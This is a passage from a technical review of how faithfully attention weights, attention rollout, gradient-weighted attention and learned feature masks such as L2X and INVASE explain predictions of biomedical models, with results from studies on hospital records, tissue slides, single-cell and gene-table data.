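A transformer with six layers and eight heads per layer has 48 sets of weights for each patient, and heads differ in how much they affect the output. Suppose one head gives lactate a weight of 0.9 and sodium 0.1, a second gives them 0.1 and 0.9, and later layers don't use the first head's output. Averaging the two heads gives both features 0.5, although only the second head affects the output and it gives sodium more weight.

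### The debate over attention as explanation

These causes show that attention weights can mislead, but not how often they do. Researchers in language processing began to measure this in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They mainly tested recurrent networks on text, including hospital discharge summaries from which the networks had to recognise diabetes or the type of anaemia.

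In their first test, Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention and by gradients, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement in the classification tasks ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, agreement rose to between 0.65 and 0.81, which suggests that the mixing of information between words in earlier layers was a major cause of the low agreement. They do not regard gradients as the correct answer, but gradients generally agreed better with the effect of deleting single words than attention did with either measure.

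In the second test, they changed only the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained network fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often changed the output only slightly, even when one word had a large weight. For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and often found very different ones. In the sepsis example, weights of 0, 0.68 and 0.32 give the same output of −0.04 as the original 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so sodium's weight could drop from the highest to zero without changing the prediction.

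Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions substantially, and it was hard to find very different weights that preserved the output. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few highly specific words identify the disease, so moving weight away from them removes the evidence.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights. The network computes its attention weights using parameters trained jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace set the weights freely for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so it is unsurprising that many combinations of 179 weights preserve a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that the existence of another explanation does not make the first one false.

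They first tested whether the models needed attention by training versions that weighted all words equally. On the diabetes data, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On one set of news articles, it barely changed, from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Biomedical researchers could run the same check before interpreting a model's attention weights.

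Next, they trained a complete second network to match the first one's outputs with different attention weights, which is a fairer test because one set of parameters has to work for every text. They measured how much the weights differed using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical weights to 0.69. For diabetes, one such network kept an F1 score of 0.775 with an average divergence of 0.41, and for anaemia another scored 0.942 with a divergence of 0.48. Networks that make nearly the same predictions can therefore use quite different weights, though the effect was smaller than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that this method failed to produce different weights in question answering or in judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the result may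 not extend beyond classification.

In their main argument for attention, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the original network's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, the simpler network scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.503 with weights from a network trained to weight words differently from the original, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with the original weights. They concluded that the original weights capture something meaningful about the words.

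The diabetes comparison is weaker than it looks, because the network that supplied the alternative weights scored only 0.690 and was not the one that had matched the original. On anaemia, the alternative weights worked as well as the originals (0.932 against 0.931). The film reviews are better evidence, because the alternative network scored 0.905 but its weights gave the simpler network only 0.700, compared with 0.905 when it used the original weights. Even so, the test shows that the weights are useful to another model. Like retraining after removal, it provides more information about which words are associated with the outcome than about which words the original model relies on.

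Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested reliance more directly by setting individual weights to zero in trained text classifiers, rescaling the rest to sum to 1, and running the remaining layers again. Rescaling keeps the summary from shrinking to a size the later layers never received in training. Because they intervened at the attention layer, they tested only whether the weights rank that layer's inputs correctly, which is a lower standard than ranking the original words correctly.

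Removing the element with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in the networks they report in detail, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84% to 90% of texts. They then removed elements in ranked order until the prediction changed, assuming that a good ranking needs few removals. Ranking by attention weight often needed fewer removals than a random order. But in every model that mixed information between words, ranking by gradients needed fewer removals than ranking by attention at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

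In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's result for separately processed words and supports using attention weights, but only in shallow models where each weight still refers to one input. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) later repeated Jain and Wallace's tests on hospital notes.

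None of these studies examined whether a highly weighted feature argues for or against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, designed a test for this. They take the feature x* with the largest score in absolute value, w(x*), remove it, and measure the fall in the model's confidence in its original prediction, ΔC. The explanation fails if

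w(x*) · ΔC < 0

that is, if a feature with a positive score turns out to have lowered the confidence, or one with a negative score to have raised it. In the sepsis example, the model gives "no sepsis" a probability of 0.51. Removing sodium raises this to 0.56, so the feature with the highest weight was evidence against the prediction and raw attention fails.

Liu and colleagues tested nine explanation methods on nine datasets of text and images and averaged the results over three ways of removing features. Raw attention failed for 31% of restaurant and business reviews, 28% of news articles and 40% of questions about images. Multiplying the weights by the length of the value vectors did about as badly overall. Gradient-weighted attention, which multiplies each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, failed for 2%, 3% and 6% respectively.

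They attribute the improvement largely to the sign of the gradient, but their own results suggest that its size matters at least as much. Using only the sign reduced the failures to 16%, 18% and 27%, while using only the size, which leaves every score positive, reduced them to 15%, 7% and 25%. The size probably helps because it rules out features like sodium, whose high weight has little effect.

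Strong evidence against a prediction can reasonably rank high if authors present the ranking as a list of influential features, whether they count for or against the prediction, but not if they present it as the reasons for a diagnosis. The test also examines only the top feature, so passing it is no evidence about the other nine in a list of ten. The deletion scores that researchers usually report can miss the problem. In two of the image models, raw attention failed the test about 40% of the time and still had good sufficiency scores.

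### Attention rollout

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced, traces weights back through the layers to the original inputs. Let W be a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over heads, in which each row shows how one position combines all the others. To allow for residual connections, they mix the table with the identity matrix I:

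A = 0.5W + 0.5I

They then multiply the tables of successive layers, so the rollout up to layer l is

R(l) = A(l) · R(l − 1)

Multiplying the tables takes the product of the weights along each path from an input to a final position, then adds up these products over all the paths.

For example, suppose a model has two layers and makes its prediction from the final representation at lactate's position. In the second layer, this position gives itself a weight of 0.2 and sodium's position 0.8, so raw attention ranks sodium first. In the first layer, sodium's position gives lactate's position a weight of 0.9 and itself 0.1, while lactate's position attends only to itself. After allowing for residual connections, the second-layer weights become 0.6 for lactate's position and 0.4 for sodium's, and sodium's position consists of 0.45 lactate and 0.55 sodium. Lactate's total is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.45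 = 0.78, and sodium's is 0.22.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They ranked words by how much the prediction changed when they blanked out each one, and computed the rank correlation between these changes and attention. The correlation for raw weights was 0.69 in the first layer but between −0.11 and 0.29 in the others. Rollout reached 0.71 in the last layer. In a transformer that classifies sentence sentiment, the correlation with gradients in the last layer was only 0.09 for raw weights and 0.13 for rollout.

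Rollout accounts for mixing across layers and, roughly, for residual connections. It still ignores the value vectors, treats all heads alike and assumes that information combines linearly, although transformers also transform each position between attention steps. Its scores have no sign, so contributions that should cancel add up instead. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that it also gives the same ranking for every class. A patient's features would appear in the same order whether the ranking was meant to explain the model's score for sepsis or its score for no sepsis. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies the method to exchanges between features and states that "influence" there refers to the approximation, not to the network's actual internal states.

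### Gradient-weighted attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined the tracing of weights through layers with gradients. For each head they multiply every attention weight by its gradient for the chosen class, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

Ā = meanₕ((∇A ⊙ A)⁺)

Here A contains the attention weights, ∇A the gradients, and the plus sign means that only positive values remain. Starting from the identity matrix, they then update the relevance table R at each layer:

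R ← R + Ā · R

The row of R for the position from which the model makes its prediction gives the ranking.

In the sepsis example, the gradient of the output with respect to each weight is the value contribution, so multiplying the weight by its gradient reproduces the product column. Setting negative values to zero leaves scores for "sepsis" of 0.06 for sodium, 0 for the platelet count and 0.20 for lactate. For "no sepsis", the signs reverse, so only the platelet count has a positive score, 0.30. The method accounts for the value vectors and produces a separate ranking for each class. It also assigns low scores to heads whose output later layers barely use, because their gradients are near zero.

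Chefer and colleagues removed patches from photographs and measured how accurately a transformer still classified them. When they removed the most relevant patches first, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 24.0 for raw attention, 20.1 for rollout and 17.3 for gradient-weighted attention. When they removed the least relevant patches first, where higher is better, the scores were 45.6, 53.1 and 54.6. In each test, rollout alone achieved more than half of the improvement over raw attention. The comparison did not include removing patches in random order. Their 2020 method, which also passes relevance scores back through every layer, scored 17.0 and 54.2, so the simpler gradient-weighted method performed about as well.

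Gradient-weighted attention needs gradients anyway, so it is fair to ask why it should use attention at all. Bastings and Filippova, whom *Order in the Court* cites, raised this question about attention as explanation in general, since other measures of importance already exist. Liu and colleagues' results provide a partial answer. Gradient-weighted attention had the fewest failures in almost all their models, while integrated gradients failed in 4% of cases in one model and 23% in another. But gradient-weighted attention did worse in transformers than in simpler models, and it failed more often as the number of layers increased.

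The method also has limits. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change in a weight, which may differ from the effect of removing a feature. Setting negative values to zero before averaging hides disagreement between heads. If a feature contributes 0.3 in one head and −0.3 in another, the contributions cancel in the output, but the feature still scores 0.15. A ranking for one class omits the evidence against that class, so a clinician who wants to see which findings counted against sepsis also needs the ranking for "no sepsis".

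## What tests of attention rankings on biomedical data found

The attention studies described so far mostly used ordinary text and photographs. Researchers have also tested attention rankings on hospital records, tissue slides, single cells and tables of gene activity. Some removed highly ranked features and measured the change in the model's output, to test how much the model relied on them. Others compared the rankings with something outside the model, such as medical coders' annotations, laboratory experiments or planted features.

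### Deletion tests on hospital records

The most favourable result on clinical data comes from the MIMIC-IV benchmark by Fan and colleagues. They trained three networks on diagnosis codes and laboratory results to predict death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The networks were a recurrent network called StageNet, StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer. They then ranked the features of about 1,000 randomly chosen records with six methods and also at random. They scored each ranking by multiplying comprehensiveness by one minus sufficiency, so a higher score was better.

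Gradient-weighted attention, one of the six methods, works only in networks with attention, which leaves six combinations of network and task. It beat random rankings in all six, SHAP in five and integrated gradients in four. Four wins out of six is weak evidence that it is more faithful than integrated gradients, because an equally good method would win at least four about a third of the time. But gradient-weighted attention ran about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which took 50 steps per record. SHAP would need an estimated 300 hours to explain the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality data.

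Fan and colleagues conclude that attention is an efficient and faithful tool "when leveraged properly". The qualification is important because their results support gradient-weighted attention, and they did not test raw attention weights. A study that ranks laboratory values by raw weights therefore cannot cite these results as evidence for its method.

The results also depended on the network. The transformer predicted length of stay with only 24% accuracy, against 58% and 59% for the other two networks, and gradient-weighted attention did poorly on it. Fan and colleagues think this was because the transformer was poorly trained. DeepLIFT, a faster relative of integrated gradients, was one of the two methods that did worse than random rankings, and it did so only in networks with attention. Fan and colleagues suspect that later parts of these networks compensate for changes in the attention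 weights, which interferes with methods that work backwards layer by layer. Adding an attention layer may therefore make attention-based explanations possible but DeepLIFT less reliable.

### Attention heatmaps of tissue slides

Raw attention did badly in a large deletion test on tissue slides. A digital slide of a tumour is too big for a network to process whole, so researchers cut it into thousands of patches. One network turns each patch into a vector, and a second network combines the vectors into a prediction for the slide, such as the tumour's subtype or the patient's risk of death. The second network usually uses attention, and researchers colour each patch by its attention weight to make a heatmap. Pathologists use these heatmaps to check that a model uses the right tissue and to search for new signs of disease.

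*Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) compared six explanation methods on ten datasets, using three types of network. The simplest takes an attention-weighted average of the patches, much like the sepsis model in the earlier example. The second is a transformer, and the third passes information between patches through a sequence model called Mamba before averaging them.

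For each slide, they removed patches from the highest-ranked to the lowest, then repeated the test in the opposite order. The area between the two prediction curves is large for a faithful ranking and about zero for a random one. Removed patches don't need to be replaced with a filler, because the networks accept any number of patches. However, a slide reduced to a handful of patches may still be unlike anything in the training data.

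Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues found that attention heatmaps were unfaithful "in almost all cases". Heatmaps of squared gradients were also often poor. The three methods that did consistently better were integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output back through the network to divide it among the inputs), and running the network on each patch alone.

The last method succeeded even though, in the simplest type of network, it ignores how much attention a patch receives on the full slide. A patch on its own gets an attention weight of 1, so the output depends only on its value contribution. Attention heatmaps show the attention weight and ignore the value contribution. The study did not test gradient-weighted attention, so it does not contradict the MIMIC-IV benchmark.

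The paper that introduced another slide model, *DTFD-MIL* (2022), shows how such heatmaps can mislead a pathologist. On slides without any tumour, the attention heatmaps always contained strongly highlighted regions. This was partly because the colour scale set the lowest weight on each slide to 0 and the highest to 1, which guarantees a bright patch on every slide. Heatmaps based on each patch's estimated probability of containing tumour correctly showed most of these regions as negative. The comparison covers parts of only five slides, but rescaling attention weights separately for each slide or patient will cause the same problem.

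### Training the same network repeatedly

Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, tested whether attention rankings stay the same when a model is retrained. They trained 1,000 versions of an attention-based LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on clinical measurements taken over time. The versions started from different random values and learned to predict death and to sort patients by severity of illness. Attention scores for the same patient differed considerably between versions, and the highest weights did not consistently fall on the same measurements at the same times. Yadav and Subbian conclude that attention is unreliable as an explanation for clinical decisions.

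This is a serious practical problem, because a doctor could see a different explanation for the same patient every time the hospital retrained its model. But the rankings may still be faithful. If one version of the model relies on creatinine and another on urea, their rankings should differ. To check whether the models themselves differ in this way, researchers can rank the features of the same networks by a second method and see whether that ranking varies as much.

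A study of medical coding comes close to making this comparison. Medical coders read a patient's hospital discharge summary and assign standard codes to the diagnoses and procedures. Neural networks can suggest codes, and an explanation highlights the words behind each suggestion so that the coder can check it. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) reports that most earlier studies of medical coding explanations used attention weights for the highlighting without comparing them with other methods.

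Edin and colleagues trained a transformer ten times on about 48,000 summaries, with a different random seed each time. They compared its explanations with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence in 61 test summaries. The table gives the mean F1 score over the ten runs, in per cent, with its standard deviation. It also gives the share of explanations in which no word scored high enough to be highlighted.

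| Method | F1, standard training | F1, trained on marked evidence | Nothing highlighted, standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6 ± 5.3 | 42.2 ± 3.7 | 21.1% |
| Input times gradient | 31.6 ± 1.2 | 32.0 ± 1.4 | 9.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9 ± 3.2 | 32.2 ± 1.7 | 5.2% |
| Attention times input times gradient | 41.5 ± 3.2 | 43.0 ± 1.9 | 3.0% |

Attention matched the marked passages better than the two gradient methods did, so it was more plausible, but its score varied more from run to run. The gradient scores came from the same ten networks and were steadier, so changes in what the networks relied on probably do not explain all of the variation in attention.

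Edin and colleagues trace much of it to punctuation, line breaks and other fragments without letters or digits. These made up 32.2% of the text but only 5.8% of the marked evidence. Plausibility and comprehensiveness were both lower in runs where attention favoured these fragments. Earlier layers may store information about nearby words at these positions, and training does not determine which positions they use, so the location can change from run to run. This is the mixing problem described earlier, and it is harder here because a doctor who sees a highlighted comma cannot tell which words it stands for. Setting these fragments' scores to zero raised attention's F1 score by almost four points.

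The middle column of the table covers an earlier group's method, which trains the attention weights to match the marked passages. This raised attention's score by more than five points but hardly changed the scores of the gradient methods. If the network had learned to use better evidence, the gradient scores should have improved too. Edin and colleagues therefore think that the extra training mainly corrected the attention weights and did little to change how the network reaches its predictions. The same check would be useful for any model trained to produce explanations that experts like.

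The last row of the table is the paper's own method, which multiplies each word's attention weight by the size of its input times gradient. This resembles gradient-weighted attention but is not the same score. In deletion tests, the combined score was more faithful than attention alone. Compared with the gradient methods, it had better comprehensiveness and slightly worse sufficiency. Attention rollout did not work well on this task.

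The annotators often marked only the first mention of a disease, so a method that highlights the second mention gets a lower F1 score even if the network used that mention. All 61 test summaries come from a single hospital.

### Attention and gene regulation in single cells

Geneformer and scGPT are transformers trained on gene activity in millions of single cells. Researchers often read a high attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. This is a claim about biology, and a model could rely heavily on two genes even if neither regulates the other. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested the claim mainly against laboratory experiments.

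Kendiukhov tested Geneformer's attention weights against experiments in which biologists silenced one gene at a time and recorded which other genes became more or less active. For each of 280 genes silenced in K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by the attention weights between them and the silenced gene. The AUROC measures how well a ranking separates the genes that responded from those that did not. Attention scored 0.704, almost the same as the 0.703 for correlation between the genes' activity, which needs no neural network. Ranking the genes by how much their activity varies between cells scored 0.881.

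The variance result considerably weakens the case for attention. A ranking by variance is the same whichever gene the biologists silenced, so it contains no information about which gene regulates which. It probably does well because some genes respond to many kinds of disturbance.

Kendiukhov repeated the test on 1,251 genes silenced in RPE1 cells, which come from the retina. Attention clearly outperformed correlation in this test (see table). The "three gene properties" are a gene's variance, its average activity and the share of cells in which the measurement missed it.

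| AUROC for predicting which genes respond | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three gene properties combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to the three properties | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

Attention still did worse than variance in RPE1 cells, and adding it to the three gene properties improved the prediction by only 0.0001. When Kendiukhov removed the part of each score that gene properties can predict, the AUROC of attention in RPE1 cells fell from 0.722 to 0.527, close to guessing, while that of correlation rose from 0.656 to 0.692. Attention's advantage over correlation therefore seems to come from tracking the properties of single genes more closely, not from identifying which gene regulates which. When biologists activated genes in K562 cells instead of silencing them, attention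 did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65).

Attention contained some biological information. In early layers, high weights tended to connect genes whose proteins interact, and in late layers they tended to connect known regulators with their targets. But this information did not help predict the outcome of the experiments beyond what simple gene properties already provided.

Kendiukhov also switched off the attention heads in Geneformer whose weights best matched a database of known regulators and their targets. The model has 18 layers with 18 heads each. Removing the 5, 10, 20 or 50 best-matching heads lowered the AUROC for silenced genes from 0.704 to 0.701 at the lowest, which was not a statistically significant change. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but significant drop. Kendiukhov concludes that the apparently regulatory heads make no causal contribution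 to predicting the experiments' results.

Switching off the top-ranked heads changed Geneformer's output 23 times as much as switching off the same number of random heads. By this measure, Geneformer relies on them more than on most. Kendiukhov measured this effect only to confirm that the interventions worked. The AUROC compares attention weights with laboratory results, so it does not measure how much Geneformer relies on these heads.

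The comparison with random heads may also be flawed. The starting value of 0.704 is the score for attention weights in layer 13. If the scores after each intervention come from the same layer, switching off heads in later layers cannot affect them, because information only flows forward. Consistent with this, switching off all of layer 14 left the score exactly unchanged. The heads that matched the database best were concentrated in late layers, while most random heads were before layer 13. This difference alone could make the random heads look more important.

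Kendiukhov acknowledges that the test also lacks a positive control, because no one has a large set of known regulatory relationships that it should be able to detect. The finding that attention adds nothing beyond simple gene properties is better supported than the ablation result, because it held in both cell types and, in K562 cells, with several ways of dividing the data.

### Finding planted features in gene tables

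The most favourable tests of raw attention were run on tabular foundation models. Developers train such a model on many artificial tables. When given a new table in which only some patients have known diagnoses, the model predicts the missing ones without further training. *TabPFN-Wide* (Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues, 2025) adapted an existing model of this kind to tables with tens of thousands of genes.

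The model represents each cell of the table as a vector and each patient's label as another. To score a gene, Kolberg and colleagues average the attention weights from the label vectors to that gene over all layers, heads and patients. The score uses no gradients. They tested it on artificial tables with 50 patients and 200 to 5,000 features, of which three, five or seven were informative and the rest were noise. Judged by how many informative features appeared at the top of the ranking, attention did about as well as the standard importance score of a random forest, a large collection of decision trees.

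López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *TabOmics*, extended the test to 30,000 features and compared TabPFN-Wide with their own new model. They measured the chance that an informative feature outranks a noise feature. As the number of features grew, this chance stayed between 0.826 and 0.859 for their model but fell from 0.728 to 0.532 for a random forest. TabPFN-Wide did about as well as the new model.

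These are good results for a score that takes almost no extra computation, but they do not show that a top-ten list is reliable. At 30,000 features, an AUROC of 0.85 means that an informative feature ranks below about 4,500 noise features on average. The average would be the same if most informative features were at the very top and a few were far down the list. Kendiukhov found that when the number of kidney cells given to scGPT rose from 200 to 1,000, the top of its attention ranking matched known gene pairs less well in all nine runs, although the AUROC of the full ranking improved.

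López-García and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the labels. At 30,000 features, TabPFN-Wide's predictions were no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.484, yet its attention weights ranked the informative features about as well as the new model's did. TabPFN-Wide therefore made no successful use of the features its attention weights identified. A ranking can do well on a test with planted features and still explain little about how the model reaches its predictions. López-García and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the scores explain individual predictions faithfully.

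The artificial tables were also easier than real gene data because they contained no redundant features. On eight real datasets, López-García and colleagues tested the rankings by training a simple classifier on the top 50 genes. Its AUROC was 0.955 with genes chosen by their model's attention, 0.949 with genes chosen by a random forest, 0.884 with random genes and 0.953 with all genes. The attention ranking selects informative genes, but its advantage over the random forest was not statistically significant. Because the classifier is a new model, this test measures association, as retraining after removal does.

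López-García and colleagues found that an average of 4.8 and 4.2 of the top ten genes in two breast cancer datasets belonged to PAM50, against 0.03 and 0.02 expected by chance. PAM50 had also defined the labels, as in the IGCN study, so they call the overlap a positive control and not independent biological validation. Kolberg and colleagues searched the literature for their top ten genes and found direct links to the disease for nine genes in breast cancer but only one in low-grade glioma, a type of brain tumour. They suggest that researchers may have studied glioma less. Neither number is easy to interpret without a matching search for randomly chosen genes.

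### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement arises because studies use the name "attention" for different scores. The hospital-record benchmark tested only gradient-weighted attention, which did well, while the tissue-slide study tested only raw attention, which did badly. Results from medical coding fit this pattern, since adding a gradient term made attention both more plausible and more faithful. The pattern would be expected if raw weights fail because they leave out the value contributions. But neither the hospital benchmark nor the slide study compared the two scores on the same data, so differences between their data may also have contributed.

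Architecture also affects the results, though no simple rule covers all of them. In Serrano and Smith's text models, attention did about as well as gradients when the network processed each word separately. The simplest slide networks also process each patch separately, yet their attention was unfaithful in almost all cases. With separate processing, we know which patch a weight belongs to, but not whether that patch raises or lowers the predicted probability. In a transformer, a weight may not even correspond to a particular word, as the medical coding study found.

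The input to a tabular foundation model includes the diagnoses of other patients, so its attention weights can respond directly to an association between a gene and the diagnosis in the table, somewhat like a statistical test. This may be why TabPFN-Wide's weights still identified informative features when its predictions had failed. An LSTM that receives one patient's measurements at a time does not have other patients' diagnoses in its input, so there is little reason to expect the good results for gene tables to carry over to it.

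The usefulness of an attention ranking depends at least as much on the question asked as on the score or the network. A researcher who wants a shortlist of genes for further study needs a ranking that finds associated genes. The TabOmics results give some support for using attention this way, provided that it beats a simple statistic such as variance. Kendiukhov's results count against using attention to support claims about gene regulation, even where it predicts experiments better than correlation does. A doctor who wants to know why a model flagged a patient needs a faithful ranking, and here the evidence favours gradient-weighted attention or integrated gradients over raw weights.

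## How feature masks are learned and how they can mislead

Raw attention weights do not account for what each feature contributes to the output. A feature mask does, because training adjusts it according to its effect on a prediction. Researchers can take a finished model and fit a separate mask for each patient, as GNNExplainer does. They can also train a selector network, which produces masks for all patients, alongside a predictor that receives only the selected features, as in L2X and INVASE. Training the two together risks encoding, in which the pattern of selected features itself carries the prediction, whatever their values. A finished model has not learned to respond to such patterns, but masks fitted to it depend on starting values and penalty settings.

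### Fitting a mask to a finished model

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, developed their method for graph neural networks in general, not only those with attention. The nodes may be genes, patients or the atoms of a molecule. The method keeps the trained network fixed and learns a mask over the graph's edges, over the nodes' features, or over both. In a simplified version for features, each feature i has an adjustable number Mᵢ, which the sigmoid function σ turns into a mask value mᵢ = σ(Mᵢ) between 0 and 1. The search minimises

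loss = −log p(m) + λ Σ mᵢ + entropy penalty

where p(m) is the probability that the network gives to its original prediction when it receives the masked input. The first term measures fidelity and is small if the prediction survives. The second penalises large masks, and λ sets how strongly. The entropy penalty pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1.

Suppose a model predicts sepsis for a patient, and its output before conversion to a probability is 2m₁ + 0.2m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the mask values for lactate and sodium. Both start at 0.5, and λ is 0.1. The masked input gives an output of 1.1, or a probability of 0.75. Raising a mask value lowers the fidelity term at a rate of (1 − 0.75) times the feature's coefficient, which is 0.50 for lactate and 0.05 for sodium. It also raises the size penalty at a rate of 0.10. The loss therefore falls if lactate's mask value goes up and sodium's goes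 down. With a step size of 10, lactate's moves to 0.73 and sodium's to 0.47. The entropy penalty doesn't affect this first step, because its slope is zero at 0.5. The method repeats this many times and ranks the features by their final mask values.

Multiplying a feature by its mask value changes nothing if the feature is already zero, so it cannot reveal the importance of such a feature, such as a gene whose lack of expression drives the prediction. Ying and colleagues therefore replace the part of each feature that the mask removes with a value z drawn from the data. The network receives z + m(x − z), where x is the feature's value and m is its mask value.

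All nodes share the same feature mask. This works for a graph of patients, where each node has many laboratory values. In a graph of genes with one activity measurement each, the feature mask would have only one entry, so researchers who want to rank genes need a mask with one value per node.

### Training a selector together with a predictor

Searching for a new mask for every patient is slow. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, introduced L2X, which trains a selector once and then explains any patient in a single pass. The selector keeps a fixed number k of features and sets the rest to zero. A new predictor q receives the result, and training maximises the average of

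log q(y | selected features), with k features selected

where y follows the output of the model to be explained. This maximises a lower limit on the mutual information between the selected features and the model's output, that is, on how much the features reveal about it. The limit k enforces sparsity, so the user has to choose it in advance.

Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number of features vary between patients. Their method replaces the fixed limit with a penalty and maximises the average of

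log q(y | selected features) − λ × (number of features selected)

Here y can be the patient's actual outcome, in which case the method explains the data and not an existing model.

In one INVASE training step, the selector takes a batch of complete records and gives each feature a probability of being kept. A random draw using these probabilities selects features for each patient, and the predictor makes a prediction from the masked record. The update adjusts the predictor to make the correct answer more probable, and the selector to favour selections that allowed good predictions from few features. Gradients cannot pass through a random yes-or-no draw, so INVASE uses a reinforcement learning technique, with a third network that predicts from the complete record as a baseline for judging selections. L2X replaces the draw with a smooth approximation during training.

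*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X implicitly trains a substitute for the original model. The original model never makes predictions from masked records, so the way it extrapolates to filler values cannot distort the feature ranking. But the ranking describes the substitute, which may reach the same predictions from different features.

### When the selection itself carries the prediction

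The training objective rewards correct predictions from few features, but does not require the predictor to use the features' values. Suppose a selector receives a patient's whole record and can determine from it whether the patient is sick. It could keep only sodium for sick patients and only potassium for healthy ones, even if neither is connected to the disease. The predictor could then classify each patient by which entry is filled in. Its predictions would be as accurate as the selector's own hidden classification, and the explanation would list sodium as the reason for every diagnosis.

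In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved that the objective rewards a selector for encoding the prediction in its choice of features. If the features fully determine the class and there are no more classes than features, the best solution under a sparsity penalty selects at most one feature per patient. With two classes, the selector can select even fewer features by keeping one for sick patients and none for healthy ones. The problem remains when outcomes are uncertain, because different patterns of selected features can encode different probabilities, and twenty features allow more than a million patterns.

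An experiment with L2X on images of handwritten digits, each made up of 784 pixels, demonstrated encoding. When L2X could select only one pixel per image, its predictor still identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for a network that received whole images. The brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits, so the information must have come from the pixel's position. High accuracy from a short list of features is therefore weak evidence that those features matter.

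### Features that decide which others matter

A jointly trained selector can also omit a feature that both its selections and the outcome depend on. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts death in patients with chest pain. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, determines which other evidence is useful. Imaging of the heart is informative if troponin is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more informative if it is normal, because the pain may then have another cause. The selector can use troponin to choose which image to pass to the predictor, then leave troponin out. The kind of image is enough to determine which rule the predictor should apply, so troponin never appears in the explanation.

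Jethani and colleagues call troponin in this example a control flow feature. They simulated three datasets with eleven features, in which the sign of the last feature determined which of the others affected the outcome. INVASE selected this feature in only 38% to 47% of cases and L2X in 24% to 62%. INVASE still predicted the outcome well, so its accuracy did not reveal the omissions. In theory, the selectors should never select such a feature when selecting more features is penalized. Jethani and colleagues attribute the cases where they did to incomplete training and to values of k large enough to include it.

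Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, describe another way to lose the feature, which explains why INVASE found it about half the time. Removed features are set to zero, and the rule in these datasets treats zero the same as a positive value. The selector can therefore remove the feature whenever it is positive, and the predictor will still apply the correct rule. In their repeat of the test, INVASE identified the feature in about 51% of cases. Correcting this error alone would have raised the share of relevant features it found from 83–90% to nearly 100%.

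### Random masks as a test and a repair

Testing for encoding requires a predictor that has not learned the selector's code. Retraining after removal, as in ROAR, does not meet this requirement because the new model trains on the selector's own patterns and can learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues propose EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on random masks. In each training case, every feature has an even chance of being kept. Which features are kept is therefore unrelated to the outcome, so the evaluator can learn only from their values. Its training maximises the average log probability it assigns to the true outcome, log q(y | randomly kept features). Researchers then give it the features a selector has chosen and compare its accuracy with that of the selector's own predictor.

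REAL-X builds the same idea into training. Each step trains the predictor on random masks and trains the selector to find a small set of features from which the predictor performs well. The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn a code. Jethani and colleagues also built a control called BASE-X, which optimises its selector in the same way but trains it jointly with the predictor. The table gives the accuracy of each method on the digits.

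| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

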